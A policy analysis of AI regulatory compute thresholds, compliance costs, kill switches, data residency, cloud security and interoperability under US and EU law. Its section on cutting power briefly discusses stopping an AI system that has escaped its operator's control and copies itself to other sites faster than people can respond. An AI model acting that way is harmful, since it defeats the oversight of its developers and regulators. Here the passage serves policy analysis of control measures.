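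New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models made by *distillation* (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) if the compute cost more than $5 million. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says that a company also had to have spent over $100 million on compute in total to count as a large developer. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

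New York's amendment replaced the law's compute-cost tests with California's $500 million revenue test, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. Both states now use the same compute threshold and count the same later training toward it. A distilled model therefore counts only if it passes 10^26 operations.

The worked example gives a sense of how far apart these lines are:

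| Law | Compute threshold | Money test | Rough cost of reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | None | $140,000 |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | None | $14 million |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million for heavier duties | $140 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million for heavier duties | $140 million |
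| California SB 1047, vetoed | 10^26 operations | Training cost over $100 million | $140 million |

Revenue is much easier to check than compute cost. Companies already report it for tax purposes, and it doesn't depend on the price of a chip-hour. But it measures how much a company sells, which can be very different from what it builds. A new laboratory could spend $2 billion of investors' money on training while selling nothing, and would have only the lighter duties in both states.

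By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's law. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether anyone else can verify whether it does. Providers' records are directly relevant to the second question.

### The dollar test in SB 1047

California's legislature had tried a direct cost test in 2024, in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047), which the governor vetoed. The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model that someone made by fine-tuning a covered one, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. (The bill also placed duties on companies that operate large computing clusters.)

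The developer had to reasonably assess the cost of training from the average market prices of cloud compute when training began, not from what it actually paid. This treated developers alike, even though Google trains on its own chips and pays no rent for them, and some developers pay less than competitors for the same machines because of large discounts. Because the price was fixed at the start, a developer could also work out before training whether the rules would cover it.

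The average price is hard to determine. Providers publish list prices, but their largest customers negotiate long contracts at confidential prices. An average of list prices would exaggerate what frontier developers pay, and an average weighted by actual sales would require the providers' contracts. The definition didn't specify which kind of average to use or how to treat reserved capacity and chips that few companies rent out. In the worked example, a 10^26 run costs less than $100 million if the hourly price is below about $1.42. Two honest developers with similar models could choose different price surveys and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applied to them.

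SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027. The dollar figures would have changed only with consumer-price inflation, which has little to do with the price of AI compute.

### What falling prices do to a threshold

As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can afford runs that reach a fixed compute threshold, while a run that reaches a fixed dollar threshold uses more compute.

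In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score fell 13-fold a year, six times faster than the price of compute. If "six times faster" compares rates of percentage decline, as their other comparisons suggest, compute gets about a third cheaper each year. At that rate, a $140 million run would cost about $39 million after three years, and $100 million would buy about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations would then have fallen outside SB 1047 because it would have cost less than $100 million. Rental prices may not follow this trend, since demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

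The 13-fold figure is for the cost of running a model, not training one. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of running a model that reached a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls less than five-fold a year.

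Other methods find much slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell five- to ten-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,200 models and estimated that prices roughly halved each year after adjusting for the models' quality. Roodman and Bye follow the best bargain available at each date, while Zhu's index covers the wider market, which probably explains part of the gap. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use enough extra tokens per task to cancel out the lower price per token.

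Zhu's estimate depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it moved the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, compared with a headline figure of 0.73. A legislature that wanted to adjust a threshold automatically by the "price of AI" would have to choose between indices that disagree this much. Regular review by people who can examine new models seems safer.

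Capable models also keep getting smaller. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Such models can stay well below the legal compute thresholds. Training a dense model with 30 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than two-thirds of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about a fifteenth of California's.

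### Inference and reused models

The thresholds don't count the compute used to run a finished model. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so running a dense model has used as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Running a popular model could use many times its training compute without bringing it closer to a legal threshold.

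FLOP are also a poor measure of inference. When a model produces an answer one token at a time, chips often sit idle until data arrives from memory or other chips, so faster memory and better links can add more capacity than faster arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate, accounting for these factors, that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who tracked only 8-bit capacity would have missed much of the increase in what AI systems can do.

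Reusing existing models creates a different problem, because a developer can start from capabilities that someone else has paid for. The EU and California treat this differently. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as the developer of the new version only if the change is significant. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the suggested test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Adding 10^25 FLOP of training to a model that took 5 × 10^25 would not meet this test, even though 10^25 is enough on its own to create a presumption of systemic risk.

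California's law counts the compute from the original training run and later modifications together. But it defines a frontier developer by the compute the person has used or intends to use, so a company that uses little compute to fine-tune another company's frontier model appears not to be covered.

Counting rules can determine whether a distilled model exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If a larger model with 1 trillion parameters generated half of those tokens, generating them took another 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, this compute counts if the data is private, and the total of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP puts the new model above the threshold. If the developer makes the data public, the total for the same model falls back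 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't count in either case.

### Runs split across providers

A developer can start a training run with one provider, copy the weights and continue with another. The whole run still counts under the law, but neither provider has a record of all of it. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in finance, where a criminal splits a large payment into smaller ones to stay below a bank's reporting limit.

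One proposal is for providers to measure the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer with 60,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. If it left after three and a half weeks, the provider would have counted only half the threshold, but would have known the size of the cluster from the first day. Records of data entering and leaving the cluster could also reveal that machines elsewhere had taken part.

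Heim and colleagues also thought that splitting a training run among providers would be impractical at the frontier. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share under a threshold set just above current models. Few companies have enough chips to run even one share. This argument is strong for a run of 10^27 operations but much weaker for one of 1.8 × 10^26, which two providers could split so that each runs fewer than 10^26.

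Large developers also have ordinary reasons to use several providers. Anthropic does, for example, so no single provider could add up all its compute. The providers could pool their records, but competitors that share details of their customers' projects may violate antitrust law. A regulator could instead collect the figures from each provider and add them up, as long as every provider identified the customer in the same way.

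### What providers know about cost

Outsiders can estimate compute costs by counting chips from sales figures, inferring a site's size from its power supply, and multiplying by published rental prices. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute bill works out to nearly $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. A single run at the 10^26 threshold would cost $140 million, or about a third of 1% of that annual bill.

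Electricity use can be estimated in a similar way. If each H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, then 70 million chip-hours use about 100 gigawatt-hours. At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $7 million, or 5% of the rent. An inspector can therefore use a power meter to help estimate how much computing took place, but can learn little from the electricity bill about what the customer paid.

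It is much harder for outsiders to find out the discounts that large customers receive, the utilisation that real jobs achieve, and the energy that a finished model uses per request. Each can change an estimate by a large factor, and companies have commercial reasons to keep them private. Knowing a customer's discount would help its competitors negotiate, and knowing its utilisation would help them work out its costs.

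*Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale*, which Google published in August 2025, reports that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a microwave oven uses in one second. The AI chips accounted for 58% of this, the host machines' processors and memory for 25%, machines kept idle in case demand surged for 10%, and overhead such as cooling for 8%. If Google had counted only the active AI chips, the figure would have been 0.10 watt-hours.

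An outsider might have estimated the lower figure from a chip's data sheet, but would have had little way of knowing how many machines were idle. Google also reported that the energy used by the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, so any estimate based on older public data would have been far too high.

Regulators and others outside Google couldn't calculate its total AI energy use from the disclosure, because Google didn't publish the number of prompts. The figure is a median, so a small share of very long requests could use much of the energy without changing it. It also covers only text prompts and excludes training. Google decided what to measure and when to publish it. A rule requiring such figures would need to fix those choices in advance so that companies' numbers were comparable.

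### What compliance costs a developer

Measuring compute is a small burden. Frontier developers already track their chips and tokens because they spend so much on them, and the Commission's 30% margin means they don't need a precise audit. Most of the cost comes from the duties that apply once a model crosses the threshold.

California's requirements include writing and updating a safety framework, publishing a report with each new model, sending the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and reporting serious incidents within 15 days. Most of the cost is staff time. If a large developer needed 50 people for this work, at $500,000 each including overheads, it would spend $25 million a year, or about 0.06% of Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute. A company that had only just passed $500 million in revenue might manage with ten people, for $5 million, or 1% of its revenue.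 These staff numbers are guesses, but the large developer would need more than ten times as many people before the cost approached 1% of Anthropic's compute spending.

Compliance is a greater burden for small projects, because much of the paperwork costs the same whatever the size of the system. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an average "high-risk" system, such as software for screening job applicants, would cost about €170,000 to supply. Meeting the requirements would cost another €6,000 to €7,000, and checking that the system met them would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these two costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's price. The greater burden on small projects is a good reason to exempt small developers from frontier rules, and a high compute threshold is an inexpensive way to do so.

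For the largest developers, delay could cost more than paperwork. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $4.8 million a day, whether or not it is in use. If a rule left it idle for a week, the developer would lose about $34 million, more than the 50 compliance staff would cost in a year. The developer could avoid much of that loss by running other work in the meantime. How quickly it could switch depends on how the cluster is built and what else is ready to run, which the provider is often better placed than a legislator to know.

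## Physical and operational limits on what rules can require

Lawmakers ask companies to stop a model, keep it in a particular country, secure it, or keep records of it. Whether a company can comply depends on how its data centres work, and often on whether the model is still in training or already has users. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities. Limits on training do little to control a dangerous model that already exists.

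### Stopping a training run

A training run is fairly easy to stop. The developer's software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights and everything else the run needs to continue. If the power fails, the run loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. If a cluster of 100,000 H100s saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an abrupt stop would waste at most 50,000 chip-hours, or $100,000 at $2 an hour, which is far less than the cost of leaving the cluster idle afterwards.

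Checkpoints also make it easy for a developer to resume a stopped run. For a dense model with 1 trillion parameters, a checkpoint takes up roughly 14 terabytes, which a developer could copy to another provider in about three hours over a 10-gigabit link. An order to stop a run therefore has to specify whether the developer may move the checkpoint, must delete it or must keep it for inspectors.

### The Phoenix trial

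The best evidence on what a data centre can interrupt comes from experiments in saving electricity. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025, in which software controlled 256 Nvidia A100 chips in an Oracle data centre. The paper's lead authors work for Emerald AI, which makes the software.

The team sorted jobs into four tiers by how much slowdown a customer would accept over three to six hours: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. Training and fine-tuning jobs could slow by 25% or 50%, but services that answered users in real time could not slow. To save power, the software could lower a chip's power limit, pause a job or give the job fewer chips.

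On two days when demand on local grids peaked, the utilities asked the cluster to cut its power use by 25%. It had to ramp down over 15 minutes, hold the cut for three hours and return gradually without overshooting its earlier level. It met the target both times. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within the slowdown its tier allowed.

How much a cluster can cut its power without disrupting real-time users depends on its mix of jobs. In one of the team's mixes, 14 of the 32 machines served real-time requests. If all the machines draw similar power, sparing those 14 from a 25% cut to the cluster means cutting power to the other 18 by about 44%. A cluster that served only real-time users could not cut power without disrupting them.

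The trial is good evidence that training can slow down or pause on request, but weak evidence that it can be halted in an emergency. The cluster kept working at 75% of its normal power, and nobody tried to stop a particular model. The operator cooperated, the team had measured each job's power use beforehand, and the real-time services ran as usual. The cluster was also hundreds of times smaller than the largest clusters.

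A later trial removed some of these advantages. In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) ran 96 newer chips in London for five days without giving the control software advance information about which jobs would run. After a surprise request, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests, it cut power by 40% in about a minute. As in the earlier trial, the jobs were training, fine-tuning and batch inference, and the cluster never stopped completely.

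### Stopping a service that people use

Williams and colleagues also tested a service that ran on 80 H100s each in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago. They sent it artificial requests and then limited the power of the Ashburn chips. When Ashburn slowed, the software that distributes requests automatically sent more of them to Chicago. The average wait for the first word of an answer in Ashburn rose by about 30 milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice.

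A well-designed service is hard to stop because it handles a stopped site as a breakdown and moves the work elsewhere. An order addressed to one data centre could therefore leave the model running at all the others. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the similar point that powerful systems run across many machines, so they cannot be shut off at any single one.

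How selectively a provider can shut off a model depends on the service it sells. If it hosts the model, it can refuse requests for that model without affecting anything else. If the customer rents bare machines, the provider may not know which ones hold the model and may have to cut off everything the customer runs. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for AI kill switches don't make clear what would be shut off.

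How a rule stops a frontier model matters because other organisations depend on the same machines. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* reports that around half of England's hospital trusts have access to AI tools that help radiologists read chest X-rays, and that 86% of UK financial firms use AI, for purposes including fraud detection. Many of these tools are probably small specialised models. An order to stop a frontier model would not affect them, but closing the building they run in would.

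Moving such users takes time. In October 2022, a court ordered the liquidation of UKCloud, a provider used by British public bodies. The government put in £20 million of working capital to keep services running while customers left, and all of them had moved by February 2023. According to the same article, a move may require data, encryption keys, licences, staff and spare capacity elsewhere, and a replacement AI service may need testing before anyone can rely on it. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown, but such a plan is of little use to a hospital that has no tested substitute.

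### Cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways to stop an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. Monitoring comes first, then revoking the system's passwords and network access, then having the developer shut down the model. If those fail, the data centre's operator can shut down the site, or network companies can disconnect it. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly option.

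Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not shut it down. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Operators already use this equipment for longer periods. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run on backup generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Some new sites generate their own power permanently (Vincent, 2026, *Power First*), so a utility could disconnect them without stopping their chips.

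Colgan and colleagues also point out that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could host an escaped system are smaller, more numerous and harder to find. If the system can copy itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power probably won't help.

Stopping data centres suddenly can also disrupt the grid and damage their equipment. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, reports that data centres cut their demand on PJM, the grid that serves Virginia, by 3 gigawatts within seconds in 2026. Grid operators have to match supply to demand continuously, and Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, argues that reliability rules have not caught up with loads that disappear this quickly. Rapid power swings wear out a data centre's batteries, generators and cooling systems, according to The Star's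 *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026). A government that ordered several of the largest sites to stop at the same instant could cause a blackout. Shutting them down over a few minutes would avoid most of that risk.

Before writing a stopping rule, a drafter would need to know the smallest unit the provider can switch off, how long that takes, and where else the same model is running. For training, the rule could require the provider to save the run, suspend it within an hour and leave the checkpoint where it is. For a service, it could require the developer and every provider hosting the model to refuse new requests, with a short grace period for listed users such as hospitals. An emergency clause could remove the grace period. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a US bill that would allow orders for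 either throttling or full shutdown. The Phoenix and London trials are evidence that throttling is feasible, but neither tested a full shutdown.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Even a large provider may not know everything that will stop working when one part of its system fails. Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in Northern Virginia disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS) for more than 14 hours. It took down the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

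AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the directory entry for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs look up DynamoDB's network address in this directory before they connect to it. Several copies of an updating program keep the addresses current, and two of them got in each other's way:

1. One copy fell far behind while applying an old list of addresses.
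2. Another copy applied the newest list and started deleting lists that were much older.
3. The slow copy overwrote the newest list with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old list, which left DynamoDB with no address at all.

Engineers identified the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the directory in a little over two and a half hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them, and it became overloaded while reconnecting. AWS had no established procedure for this. Customers had trouble starting new machines until the following afternoon.

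Machines that were already running stayed up, so a training run in progress could have continued, but a customer who had paused one that evening might have been unable to restart it. A stop order sent through the normal controls might also have been delayed. AWS lists shutdown among the changes that its management system handles, and that system could not change the state of machines on servers that had lost contact until those servers reconnected.

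The effects also reached other regions, where some customers could not sign in to the AWS console. For about an hour and a half, users of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, who signed in with a common type of account could not run queries in any region, because a defect made the software send requests to a service in Virginia. A company in Frankfurt could have kept all its data in Germany and still been unable to query it.

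AWS called this a defect, so it might not have been on a list of dependencies if a regulator had requested one beforehand. Requiring providers to test what happens when a region goes offline would be more likely to find such problems than asking them to declare their dependencies.

### Keeping a model in one country

*Data-residency* rules require companies to keep certain data inside a country. Governments adopt them for privacy, security or control, and could apply them to model weights or users' prompts.

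Distance is often a small obstacle to rules about where AI runs. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each extra 1,000 kilometres adds about 10 milliseconds to a round trip. A chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, so users would barely notice if it ran on another continent. The delay matters more for live speech or for checking a card payment. It matters most between the machines in a training run, which is why they are usually in one place anyway. A rule that keeps training in a country is therefore easy to follow if the country has a large enough cluster.

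Services are harder to keep within one country because they rely on *failover*, switching to other machines when some break down. A cloud region contains several "availability zones", designed so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. But the whole region can still fail, as Virginia's did, and providers advise customers to use more than one region. A strict residency rule prohibits this in a country with only one region.

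Spare capacity is more expensive for a service that runs in few regions. To cover the loss of one region, a service split equally across four needs a third more capacity than it normally uses, while a service split across two needs double. If the service normally uses 30,000 accelerators, it needs 10,000 spare chips in the first case and 30,000 in the second, in a market where demand exceeds supply. There may also not be enough electricity to run them. The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning* reports that the utility Entergy told Amazon it would have to start taking the company's Mississippi data centres off the grid at peak times.

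Brackett argues that location is at best a proxy for security and that residency rules can make services less reliable. Ukraine suspended its residency requirements as it prepared for Russia's invasion, and moved essential government data abroad in case its data centres were destroyed. Estonia keeps a "data embassy" in Luxembourg for the same purpose. These cases are a strong argument for allowing backups abroad, but they don't refute the concern that a foreign power could cut off a government's access.

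Rules about staff also create problems. The US Defense Department restricted who could work on its cloud systems. According to ProPublica reporting that Brackett cites, Microsoft responded by having "digital escorts" with security clearances supervise engineers, some of them in China, but the escorts lacked the expertise to judge what the engineers were doing. The cloud could meet a rule about the location of its machines while someone on another continent operated them. Microsoft has reportedly ended the practice for the department.

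A drafter would need the provider to disclose how many regions it has in the country, how many spare accelerators those regions have, and which functions depend on systems or staff abroad. A rule that the model must stay in the country could then be split into separate duties covering where the provider stores the weights, where it processes prompts, and who may administer the machines. In a country with only one region, the rule could name other countries to which the service may fail over during an outage. If the government's main fear is foreign interference, it should regulate administration more strictly than storage. AWS has promised a separate European cloud with no operational control from outside the EU, which addresses that fear more directly than storing the data in Europe does.

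### Who protects what

Cloud security is a divided job. The provider protects the building, the hardware and the systems that separate one customer from another. The customer decides who may log in and what they may do. The tasks in between move from the customer to the provider as the service becomes more complete:

| Task | Bare machines | Managed platform | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding the building and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
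| Updating the operating system | Customer | Mostly provider | Provider |
| Securing the customer's own code | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Controlling the customer's accounts | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Protecting the weights in use | Mostly customer | Shared | Provider and model's developer |

Security failures occur on both the customer's side and the provider's. Brackett cites a 2023 experiment by the security firm Orca, in which attackers used AWS keys within two minutes of their exposure on a public website. Better security on Amazon's side would not have prevented this. The security firm Wiz found similar flaws in how Microsoft and Google had each built a popular database into their clouds, which customers could not have fixed.

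Rules about where encryption keys are kept can move a risk without removing it. Some governments want customers to keep their keys outside the provider's systems so that the provider cannot read the data. The customer then has to trust another company, or its own staff, to guard the keys. Attackers target outside firms too, and have repeatedly attacked Okta, which manages logins for other businesses.

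Protection against a foreign intelligence service requires a different kind of data centre. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites with strict internal partitions, links that physically restrict data to one direction, and software with mathematically proven critical properties. RAND considers such sites feasible with existing technology and recommends them for national security and emergency response. A law that required this level of security for every frontier model would in effect require new data centres, so it would have to allow years for compliance. It would also make failover to a backup site harder, because every extra copy of the weights would have to be guarded too.

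Lawmakers need to establish who controls each protection for each type of service. A law that requires "the provider" to prevent theft of model weights would hold a company that rents out bare machines responsible for passwords it cannot see. A better rule would make the provider responsible for isolation between customers and for access by its own staff, and the developer responsible for its accounts and code. For hosted models, the law could require the two companies to state in their contract who protects the weights.

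The rule should also let providers fix security flaws quickly. Brackett reports that Google found the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers had fallen from 32 days to five. If a provider needed a regulator's approval for every change to a certified system, attackers could exploit a flaw before the regulator approved the fix.

### Keeping records

The cost of a record-keeping rule depends mostly on how often the provider must take readings. Nine readings a second from each of 100,000 chips, at eight bytes per reading, come to about 620 gigabytes a day, or 227 terabytes a year. At a typical cloud price of about $20 per terabyte a month, storing a full year of readings would cost under $5,000 a month. A probe on every chip that took ten million samples a second, like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used, would produce about 170,000 terabytes a day at two bytes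 per sample, which is more than any sensible rule would require a provider to keep.

Providers may also lack the power data that a rule's drafters expect them to have. In the test between Ashburn and Chicago, the researchers' software read each chip's power every five seconds, while Oracle supplied readings for whole racks once a minute. In London, the chips gave readings every second, but the provider's meters took readings only every 20 seconds or every minute. A law requiring providers to keep per-second power data for every chip could force some to install new meters or put software on their customers' machines.

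Retention periods vary for similar reasons. A company keeps bills for years because tax authorities may ask for them, but it has little reason to keep detailed machine readings once engineers have fixed a fault. AWS promises to keep its public summaries of major incidents available for at least five years, but this does not oblige it to keep the raw data. If investigators want data from the weeks before an accident, the law has to require providers to keep such data routinely. One inexpensive approach is to require providers to keep detailed readings for 90 days and hourly averages for several years, and to preserve the detailed readings for longer when an authority asks.

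A hosted model often processes requests from many customers on the same chip at once, so the provider cannot attribute the chip's power use to any one of them. It can instead record how many tokens each customer sent and received, and divide the computing among them in proportion. A regulator who seized a shared machine's full logs would also get information about customers unrelated to the investigation. Rules should therefore require records by account for hosted models, but can require them by machine for dedicated clusters.

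Records can also be unavailable when investigators most need them. Converge Digest listed CloudTrail, which logs who did what in a customer's AWS account, among more than 75 services affected by the October outage. Customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours. AWS expected to finish filling in delayed data for its call-centre service by 28 October, eight days after the outage ended. A drafter who wants reports within 24 hours would need to find out how long a provider takes to recover its logs after a failure. The rule could then require a first report on time, marked as incomplete, and a corrected one after the provider recovers the missing records.

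## Interoperability between clouds and between legal regimes

When a cloud fails or shuts a customer out, the customer can keep operating only if its AI system can run elsewhere. *Technical interoperability* is the ability to move a system between providers, or spread it over several, without rebuilding it. *Regulatory interoperability* is the ability to use evidence produced for one government, such as a security audit, to meet another's requirements. A system can have one without the other. For example, a company might copy a model from Virginia to Frankfurt in an afternoon but then wait months for the certificate that a German hospital needs before it can use the model.

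### What ties a system to one cloud

Any group of chips with enough memory can hold a model's weights, but the software that runs the model is much less portable because engineers tune it for particular chips. Nvidia's GPUs use Nvidia's own programming system, CUDA, while Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium each need different tools. The rest of the system usually depends on the provider's own storage, databases and login controls, which use different commands on each cloud.

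*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, adds several commercial ties that keep customers with a provider. Large datasets take a long time to move, and providers charge for moving them out. Providers also offer private discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount, and give some customers cloud credits. A start-up that builds its product on free credits will probably have written a lot of provider-specific code by the time it has to pay.

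The largest AI developers can afford to avoid some of this. Anthropic runs Claude on both Amazon's and Google's chips and pays engineers to maintain software for each. Few smaller companies could afford to do the same.

### Moving a model from Amazon to Microsoft

Suppose an insurance company uses a model with 70 billion parameters to read accident reports and draft replies. It runs the model on 200 of Amazon's Trainium chips, at $2 per chip-hour. The company fine-tuned the model from one whose weights anyone can download, so it is free to take the result elsewhere. It decides to move to Nvidia chips on Microsoft's Azure.

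1. It copies the files. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit link can carry in about two minutes. At 9 cents a gigabyte, the transfer costs about $13. The company's archive of 500 terabytes of reports and photographs takes nearly five days and costs between $25,000 and $45,000 at 5 to 9 cents a gigabyte.
2. It replaces the software that runs the model on Trainium with software for Nvidia chips. Engineers have to rewrite any code that they had tuned by hand.
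3. It reconnects the model to everything around it. On Amazon, the arrival of a new report in storage started the model automatically. Azure's storage has to do the same, and the system has to retry a failed job without sending a customer half a letter.
4. It sets up new controls, including who may read the reports, which filter removes private details and where the logs go. An auditor who approved the old controls may have to examine the new ones.
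5. It tests the result. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the model will sometimes give a different answer to the same question. If the company keeps the old system running for six weeks while it compares the two, the extra machines cost about $400,000.

GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) illustrates the third step with an online shop that copies all its photographs to a new cloud, then finds that new uploads no longer reach its catalogue. Amazon and Microsoft use different formats for the message that announces an upload. An open format called CloudEvents can reduce the translation work, but the shop still has to rebuild its permissions and error handling.

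The insurer may also have promised to spend $10 million with Amazon over three years in return for a discount. If it leaves after spending $7 million, it could still owe the other $3 million. The fee for moving data would then be only about 1% of the cost of leaving, even before counting the engineers' time.

The move would have been easier if the company had originally rented Nvidia chips from Amazon, though it might have paid more for them. Customers of a hosted model cannot take the weights with them, but if both clouds host the same model, they can switch by changing little more than the account and the address they send requests to.

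### What the Data Act changes

The EU's Data Act applies to cloud providers of every size. From 12 January 2027, they may no longer charge customers for switching, including for transferring data out. Amazon says in *Why applying the DMA to cloud would regulate away EU competitiveness* that it has waived transfer fees since 2024 for customers who leave it entirely. Under the Act, customers who use several clouds at once still pay transfer fees, but at a reduced rate.

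The other duties depend on the type of service. A provider that rents out infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help a departing customer get comparable results from the functions that the old and new services share. For other cloud services, the law covers open interfaces and data export. GeekRadar notes that the ban on switching charges does not apply to a provider's normal bills, early-termination terms, or what the customer spends on its own engineers.

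In the insurer's case, the Act would therefore remove only the smallest cost. Amazon would have to help with functions that Azure also offers, such as basic storage. It probably would not have to make code written for Trainium run on another company's chips, because the two clouds don't share that function.

### Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers

On 8 December 2026 the EU brought the two largest cloud providers under a second law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA places extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms through which businesses reach their customers. AWS and Azure are the first cloud services listed under the Act.

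Neither AWS nor Azure met the numerical thresholds in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that cloud companies mostly sell to other companies, so the individuals who ultimately use their services are hard to count. The European Commission instead used its power to investigate services below the thresholds.

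The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) gives five reasons for the designation. Amazon and Microsoft are the EU's largest cloud providers, many businesses depend on them to serve consumers, and they have led the market for nearly two decades. Their proprietary features make it difficult for customers to leave, and their investments in AI reinforce all of this. The Commission had been more specific about AI in its preliminary findings in June, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). It said that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" and that the two companies seemed to be keeping much of the new demand within their own ecosystems.

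Amazon and Microsoft have six months, until June 2027, to comply, and risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover if they don't. They must let customers move data out continuously and in real time, and must not restrict switching between software services that customers reach through their clouds. According to a Commission official cited in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026), they also may not use information from services hosted on their clouds to compete with others, or impose disproportionate penalties on customers who end a contract. The insurer's $3 million might be such a penalty or fair repayment of a discount.

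The ban on using customers' information matters to AI developers because they may rent compute from a company that trains competing models. If the ban covers telemetry, developers would have less reason to fear that a provider monitoring their training runs for a regulator would pass what it learned to its own lab.

It is uncertain how much else the DMA can do. Kirkwood notes that legislators wrote few of its articles with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law suits the cloud market. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, a paper published by Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, proposes applying the DMA's ban on tying products together to the systems that manage customers' logins. Login systems are hard to replace because nearly every other service relies on them.

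Amazon says the designation is wrong on the facts and the law, and will appeal to the EU courts. Before the designation, it argued that a cloud provider is not a gateway, because it neither sees what its customers offer their users nor decides which businesses can reach which consumers. Many customers use the cloud only for internal work such as accounting. Microsoft objects that the Commission ignored Google, whose cloud is growing faster.

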